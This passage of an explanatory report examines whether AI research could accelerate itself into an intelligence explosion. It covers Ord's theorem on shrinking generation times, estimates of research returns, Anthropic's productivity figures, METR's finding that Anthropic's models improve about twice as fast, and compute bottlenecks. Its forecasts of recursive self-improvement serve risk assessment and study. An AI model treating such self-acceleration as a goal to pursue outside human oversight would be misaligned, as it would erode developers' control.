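
### Improvement in rounds

A continuous equation assumes that each gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But an AI company has to find an improvement, test it, train a model that includes it and put that model to work before the improvement can help find others, and this cycle can take months. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back.

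With p = 2, the continuous equation took A from 1 to infinity in a year, but A stays finite if the system improves in a finite number of rounds during that year. If it improves once, at the end of the year, A rises from 1 to 2. With two rounds A reaches 2.6, with four 3.7, and with twelve 6.9.

If the rounds stay a year long, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3.2 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, and the time needed to double A shrinks towards zero. But A is always finite, whatever f(A) is, because only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date and each has added a finite amount.

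The only way to get an asymptote is for the rounds themselves to get shorter. Ord proves a simple theorem about this generation time. Growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up to infinity.

The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A is finite on every date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level no matter how many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish before some date, and together they raise A past every level.

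Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. A soon becomes too large to write out, but the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds now total about 100.6 years, but the gains have no finite total, so A goes to infinity within that time.

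Ord therefore thinks that singular growth is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, and that the default expectation should be growth that is faster than exponential but never singular. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous model in which improvements take a fixed time to reach the research workforce. Any delay, however short, removes the asymptote.

AI companies run many feedback loops at once, and some of them take only seconds. Singular growth is still impossible as long as no loop can get shorter than some minimum time. But the theorem allows growth so fast that people living through it would hardly care that the curve had no vertical asymptote. In the model of Li and colleagues, if λ/β is 1.386 and deployment takes three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had settled into this pattern and reached 10 times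 its starting level would go on to reach 100 times that starting level, then 10,000 times, then 100 million times, at intervals of about six months.

### Solomonoff's doublings and a floor of one month

The best-known example of shrinking generation times is Solomonoff's speed explosion. In Ord's version, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, and because the researchers then run twice as fast, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The generation times add up to four years and the speed doubles without limit, so both conditions hold and computing speed becomes infinite at year 4.

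Solomonoff's own model also included money. While people did all the research, the cost of computing halved every four years. A steady budget bought machines that joined them. If each year's budget bought machines equal to the whole computer science community at the starting price, the model reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the falling cost. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold. In the 11-year case, he expected growth by a factor of at least 100.

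Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used an even simpler model, in which every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, chips improve exponentially, as they have in the past. If computers add the knowledge instead, in proportion to their speed V, then dV/dt = V², which is the p = 2 case, and speed becomes infinite in a finite time. By Ord's account, Moravec then found that speed doesn't have to rise exponentially from one generation of computers to the next for this to happen. The generation times add up to a finite total if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

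All these models assume that a round can become as short as we like. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because it takes that long to make and install the new equipment. The first five doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 1.5 months, a total of 3.875 years, and make computers 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would have taken about three weeks without the limit, but it takes a month, and so does every later one, so growth is exponential from then on.

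With the floor, computers at year 4 are 64 times as fast as at the start, whereas in the original model their speed is infinite by then. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start. The floor prevents the singularity, but growth is still explosive. The speed of that growth also depends heavily on how low the floor is. If it were one day, the acceleration would continue through ten doublings, and computers would then double in speed every day.

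Ord expects real feedback loops to have minimum times too. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting an agent's harness can take seconds. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system (an AI that redesigns its harness is still the same model), so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. AI could probably shorten the longer loops a great deal before reaching their minimums, as in a scenario by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson where AI keeps cutting its own training time.

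If each round improves A by a fixed percentage, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, the growth rate stops rising and growth is exponential again, now at machine speed. Much later, growth levels off as A approaches a ceiling, of which Ord lists several kinds.

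The order of these phases depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. If A reached its ceiling before the generation time reached its floor, there would be no long exponential phase. If the percentage gain rose from round to round, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would remain faster than exponential even after the generation time stopped falling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption for similar reasons, and adds that nobody yet knows at what point friction would set in for automated AI research.

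### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Whether growth counts as "faster than exponential" depends on what we measure, because taking logarithms can turn one kind of growth into another, as with chess ratings. If A follows the A log A equation, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

This choice matters less for singular growth. If A goes to infinity at year 4, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date, so researchers looking for a singularity can use either a scale or its logarithm.

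Other pairs of measures show completely different patterns of improvement. One such pair is METR's time horizon and reliability, which are closely related. If a model has the same small chance of ruining a task in every hour it works, its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 0.69 divided by that chance. A failure rate of 7% an hour therefore gives a horizon of about 10 hours. If the failure rate then falls by one percentage point a month, the horizon grows from 10 hours to 12, 14, 17, 23, 35 and 69, and becomes infinite in the seventh month.

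This would look like a singularity on a chart of time horizons, but on a chart of failure rates it is a straight line that reaches zero. Few real systems ever become perfectly reliable, but perfect reliability is not paradoxical. An infinite horizon would mean only that the model never fails at the kind of tasks in the test. The model could still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation.

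Ord compares an infinite time horizon to the infinity at the outer boundary of a black hole in the first mathematical description of one. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the centre, came from the choice of coordinates. Ord also doubts that longer horizons would shorten generation times much, because they measure how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

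Efficiency has a related weakness, because even unlimited effective compute might not make a system good at work where no automatic check can score its attempts. If so, efficiency could go to infinity in the model while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. We can't tell whether a forecast of an "explosion" is a forecast of superintelligence unless it specifies what would explode.

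### Why a record of acceleration can't settle it

The growth rate of AI ability could keep rising without ability ever becoming infinite. Suppose that a measure of ability, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, A will be about 310 times its starting value after a year and will still be finite at every later date. The equation dA/dt = kA^p excludes this possibility, because its growth rate rises only if p is above 1, and A then becomes infinite within a finite time.

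More data of the same kind would not help. Whether an infinite series has a finite total depends only on its later terms, and any record contains only the earlier ones. In Solomonoff's example, the versions with and without a one-month floor are identical for the first 3.875 years. A system whose growth is slowing today may also accelerate later and turn out more explosive than its record suggests. Ord therefore concludes that without strong assumptions about f(A), local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

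World population is the classic warning against extrapolating a growth curve. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world population was still finite. The curve described the previous two millennia well, but it didn't show how long the pattern would last.

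Even if the power law is exactly right, acceleration can be hard to detect in time. Li and colleagues change the continuous model so that improvements arrive at random moments, then consider an almost ideally placed observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The observer only has to distinguish this acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

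If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves around 10 months before infinity. If each one doubles A, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two. Large, rare improvements thus give much less warning. If the observer doesn't know the strength of the acceleration, and it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough. (The months come from illustrative values and aren't a forecast.)

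Randomness and uncertainty about the exponent p also make any predicted date less certain. With improvements that each double A, the average time to infinity in this model is 19 months, but the middle 90% of outcomes range from about 10 to 32 months. Values of p just above 1 make the date much later. If we can't rule them out, the average waiting time is infinite, even assuming that p is above 1 and a singularity is certain.

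Measuring the exponent is still useful. An exponent that stays above 1 is evidence for an explosion, and one that stays below 1 is evidence against it, though neither is conclusive. Much of the danger also doesn't depend on how the curve behaves in the limit. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

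Ord suggests that researchers track generation time too, and that the leading AI companies be required to report it, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence because it is measured in days or months, and engineers have some idea how much shorter a training run could get. In Solomonoff's example, anyone timing the doublings would notice the floor at the sixth, when computers were only 32 times as fast as at the start.

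## How strong the feedback is today

Whether AI research could keep speeding itself up depends largely on the returns ratio λ/β, which economists can estimate from a field's history. If research effort and the technology it produces have both grown at steady rates, λ/β is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's growth rate. At a ratio of 1, the technology doubles each time research effort doubles, while at 0.5, effort has to double twice for the technology to double once.

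The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistor density on chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because 18-fold growth is only a little over four doublings of effort, and density doubled about 20 times in the same four decades. The ratio for chips was therefore about 5, while for the American economy as a whole it was nearer to a third. Despite the high ratio, chips didn't set off an explosion, because people did the research and better chips didn't create more people. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the same study that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

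In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied a similar analysis to software and estimated a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, just below the threshold. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence for AI and argued that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates the research. All these studies used data from years when people did nearly all the work.

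For AI itself, the ratio depends on whose estimate of algorithmic efficiency we use. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so suppose that research effort triples every year. The efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect then give very different answers:

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
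|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | the whole of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | the whole of training | 2.1 |

The research effort is uncertain too, because AI agents now do part of the work and companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on running them. If we counted the agents, research effort would have grown more than threefold recently, and the ratio would be lower.

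### Three numbers whose product must exceed 1

A high λ/β would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if AI did all the research and every gain in efficiency added researchers in proportion. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

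The return to research, λ/β, is set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year in the underlying estimates.

The last link comes from plotting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the computation used to train them. Doubling the computation adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. They measure capability as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, so the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is 6.5.

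The middle link, ε, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition becomes 1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε must be above 0.15, meaning that each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%. At 15%, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, just enough to double efficiency again in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

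No study has measured ε directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from staff reports. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

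The loop's strength, meaning the product of the three numbers, is then about 0.56. But the inputs are so uncertain that reasonable changes to them move the result a long way in both directions:

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Staff output up 4 times, all of it counted as research effort; λ/β = 1 | 0.56 |
| The same, but staff work is half of what research needs | 0.28 |
| Staff output up 2 times, and staff work is a third of what research needs | 0.09 |
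| Staff output up 4 times, all of it counted; λ/β = 2.1 | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the top row is generous, because research also uses computing power, so a fourfold gain in what staff produce increases research output less than fourfold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The bottom row crosses the threshold, but it uses the highest estimate of efficiency growth, which fits badly with the benchmark record. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute grew four- or fivefold, as it has in the past, the best models should gain about 25 ECI points a year, but they have gained about 14.

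An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Suppose AI raised staff output to 1.5 times its original level over the first eight points, and to 4 times the original level by the sixteenth. The gain per point would have risen from about 5% to 13%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain probably is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but could become so in the near future.

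### What Anthropic's productivity figures measure

Most of the public evidence on the middle link comes from Anthropic, which published three figures in June 2026. All three overstate how much research has sped up, for different reasons.

The first is Claude's share of merged code, which was in the low single digits before February 2025 and has since passed 80%. This measures who wrote the code, but an engineer still decides what to build, directs the model and reviews the result. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, having it all written instantly would at most double the engineer's output, provided the rest of the job stayed the same.

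The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they didn't save it four years of labour.

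The eightfold figure may still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. If every research result needed a fixed amount of code and coding had taken half the time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers found much more code worth having. Others at METR disagree. The argument's weak spot, as a commenter on Kwa's note points out, is that a team can test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

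The third figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold speed-up would be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings, reading and thinking. The author considers this very unlikely.

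People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved enormously since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey of technical workers (2026), METR asked about speed and value separately. The distinction matters because AI may help most with the least valuable tasks, in which case someone who finishes tasks three times as fast could produce much less than three times the value. Cunningham and colleagues report that respondents put their gains at between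 1.4 and 2 times.

If we use 2 instead of 4 in the calibration and change nothing else, the gain per ECI point falls from 9% to about 4%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve is more direct than relying on how productive people feel. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the findings.

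The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models that the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

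The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, and METR is unsure how far progress on them carries over to messier work.

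Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once unreleased internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, although it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

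Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The 1.9 figure is public and comes with an interval, but the 80% figure rests mainly on METR's judgment of data that outsiders can't see. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

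METR's conclusion is not far from Anthropic's private view. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

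This was faster than most forecasters had expected. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### A new training method as a rival explanation

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI helping to build AI. In 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Hardly anyone attributed the 2024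 speed-up to coding agents, because the agents weren't good enough then.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. The best models' rate of progress doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models improved faster, while Anthropic's rate did not change. Anthropic's rate then doubled in late 2025, which put it in the lead. If AI had caused a further acceleration across the industry, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as it was before 2024, but each company's rate has doubled only once.

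This would explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it counts all developers, and it fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. The main evidence against it is METR's judgment, based on the redacted data, that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration that continues today. A new training method could in principle keep progress faster for years without any feedback, so the length of the speed-up doesn't show whether feedback is causing it either.

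A mixture of causes is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points fit quite well if Mythos brought a one-off jump and progress then continued at 1.63 times its earlier rate. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but it doesn't rule out a jump followed by faster progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If AI labour didn't cause the recent speed-up, as the sceptical explanation holds, then the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the last stage is stronger than it seemed. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has to raise their estimate of at least one stage. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger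 than he had believed. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the loop.

### Cotra's extrapolation

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not work on her METR colleagues' assessment or see its redacted parts.

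AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each has supplied half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra's best guess is therefore that researchers would currently have to work about ten times as fast, though she is very uncertain. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally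 report that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Those researchers would get more done than a staff ten times as large, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with better models helping researchers produce still better models sooner. On a naive extrapolation, this would lead to superintelligence within a year. The argument for a tenfold speed-up doesn't show that the acceleration will compound, and her point about easy ideas counts against it. If researchers need an ever larger boost just to keep progress twice as fast, they need an even larger one to make it faster still.

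Even taken at face value, the staff's very high self-estimates don't show the boost growing quickly enough for the loop to sustain its own acceleration either. The fourfold estimate dates from March 2026 and the twelvefold one from around the beginning of November. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 29 points a year, which is about 18 points over that period. A rise from 4 to 12 over 18 points is about 6% a point, below both the 15% threshold and the 9% average that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. This is only a rough check, because an informal report and a formal poll aren't really comparable.

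### How a weak loop can double the pace

Suppose extra staff and chips raise the models' capability by 1%, and the feedback loop has a strength of 0.5. The improved models help researchers add another 0.5%, those models help add 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback. It stays twice as fast while staff and chips keep growing at the same rate, and it slows down if they stop growing.

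In general, a loop of strength *s* multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*) once progress has settled down, provided *s* is below 1. We can therefore turn METR's possible speed-ups into strengths, on the assumption that feedback caused the whole speed-up and was negligible before it:

| Speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 0.09 |
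| 1.4 times | models from all developers | 0.29 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main measurement | 0.47 |
| 2.8 times | top of METR's 95% interval | 0.64 |

If AI caused only 80% of the main acceleration, the strength is about 0.42. Cunningham and colleagues' figures gave 0.56 by a completely different method, and a strength of 0.56 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. The two estimates are closer than we should expect given their uncertainties, and both put the loop at roughly half the strength it would need.

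The formula assumes that progress has settled at its new pace, which may not be true. A loop with a strength above 1 would also have made progress twice as fast on its way to three and four times as fast, so a single measurement can't distinguish the two cases. Later scores could distinguish them, because a weak loop of constant strength would keep Anthropic's scores rising in a straight line at the new, steeper rate, while a self-sustaining loop would make the line curve upwards. In nostalgebraist's judgment, the scores since late 2025 are roughly a straight line, but the data are sparse and noisy.

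The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is five to ten times too weak for an explosion. If he means the same product of three numbers, its strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback has made progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's main measurement contradicts this unless most of the speed-up had another cause, such as reasoning training. But the calibration also gives a strength close to Naam's range, 0.09, on the pessimistic but defensible assumptions that AI has only doubled staff output and that staff work is a third of what research needs.

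Nathan Lambert calls a loop of this kind "lossy self-improvement". He argues that AI helps build better AI, but each turn of the loop loses part of the gain to friction, so progress can be fast without accelerating indefinitely. In the terms used here, a lossy loop has a strength below 1. This is compatible with METR's main finding, since a loop that loses half of each gain still doubles the pace.

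Cotra's extrapolation and these two sceptical views therefore differ less about how strong the feedback is now than about how it will change. Naam's figure holds only if AI has contributed little so far, and the public evidence on that is mixed. Lambert's view depends on the losses persisting as models improve. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if each new model helps researchers more than the last, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That could happen if AI takes over the parts of research that people still do, because those parts currently limit how much automating the rest can help. It might not happen if the gains are mostly in work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such work is more likely in the near term than one across all capabilities.

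Progress could become extremely fast even if the strength of the feedback stayed below 1. At a strength of 0.5, progress would be twice as fast as without feedback. At 0.8 it would be five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times. Small measurement errors would also matter much more at 0.9 than they do now. An estimate of 0.9 that was off by 0.1 in either direction could mean anything from a fivefold speed-up to one with no limit in the model. To track changes in the strength, researchers would need regular figures for algorithmic efficiency, for spending on each research input, and for how much each new model adds to research. The companies have most of this information, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report, on the grounds that such details could help other developers speed up.

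## Whether computing power for experiments holds the loop back

Estimates of the loop's strength usually combine everything that goes into research into one quantity, "research effort". AI greatly increases one part, thinking, but does less to increase the other main part, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If progress needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, a company could run a million AI researchers and advance only slightly faster, because most of them would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

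### Where the research compute goes

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work by reading its description. They have to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. They often repeat this at several model sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

Epoch AI's figure of 90% for OpenAI's experimental compute covers everything except the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether only OpenAI had so large a share. They used figures that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, although OpenAI's budget of $5 billion was about 35 times MiniMax's.

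Some of the remainder pays for generating training data and for models the companies never release, so it isn't all spent on testing ideas. The figures are also in dollars, and experiments get less computation per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between runs and after failed jobs. Even so, these companies spend three to nine times as much on everything that leads up to a final run as on the run itself.

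### How easily thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-cutting company will use σ% more compute per worker. The standard formula that keeps σ constant is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour (human or AI) and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

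Suppose AI raises labour 100-fold while experimental compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. At σ = 0.5 the inner exponents are −1, so F rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), which is just under 2. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
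| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is below 1, even infinite labour brings only a finite gain when compute is fixed. But at 0.9 the limit is so high that it would hardly matter for a long time, so compute will soon stop an intelligence explosion only if σ is well below 1.

Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast. That estimate assumed that progress rises with the square root of labour, which is the σ = 1 row. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could double research effort. If AI labour has made algorithmic progress two or three times as fast, either σ is higher than 0.5 or labour has much more than half the weight.

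Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's research equation. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the number of chips is fixed. In the notation used earlier, the condition for explosive growth is then:

- λ/β above 1, if σ is above 1
- λ/β above 1/(1−γ), if σ is exactly 1
- β below zero, if σ is below 1.

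With equal weights, the middle condition requires λ/β above 2, and only the highest estimate in the previous section exceeds that. A β below zero would mean that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. Over the past decade compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they looked at how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that thinking replaces compute easily.

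They then counted experiments instead of raw computation. If an experiment is informative only when it uses an AI model nearly as large as the best current ones, experiments get more expensive as those models grow. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of computation fell. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their mathematical model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

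If the number of chips is fixed, an intelligence explosion is therefore possible under the first specification and practically ruled out under the second. Whitfill and Wu note that the first uses better data, but that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer.

The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. No company had published its spending on experiments for all these years, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that research compute was several times training compute, though the sources may differ in what they count as training. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be off, especially the second, which in effect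 assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

The first estimate, a σ of 2.58, also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them in a different way, σ came out at 0.89, below the threshold of 1. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their own model the two values have opposite implications for an explosion.

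Better records might not settle the question either, because these companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time between 2014 and 2024. None of them increased its labour a hundredfold while its supply of chips stayed the same, as would happen under full automation.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

One reason to think experiments must be large comes from the history of language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform as well. All the changes they tested, combined, made training only 7.9 times as efficient.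 (Multiplying the separate gains together would have predicted 21.7, so improvements that look good individually partly overlap.)

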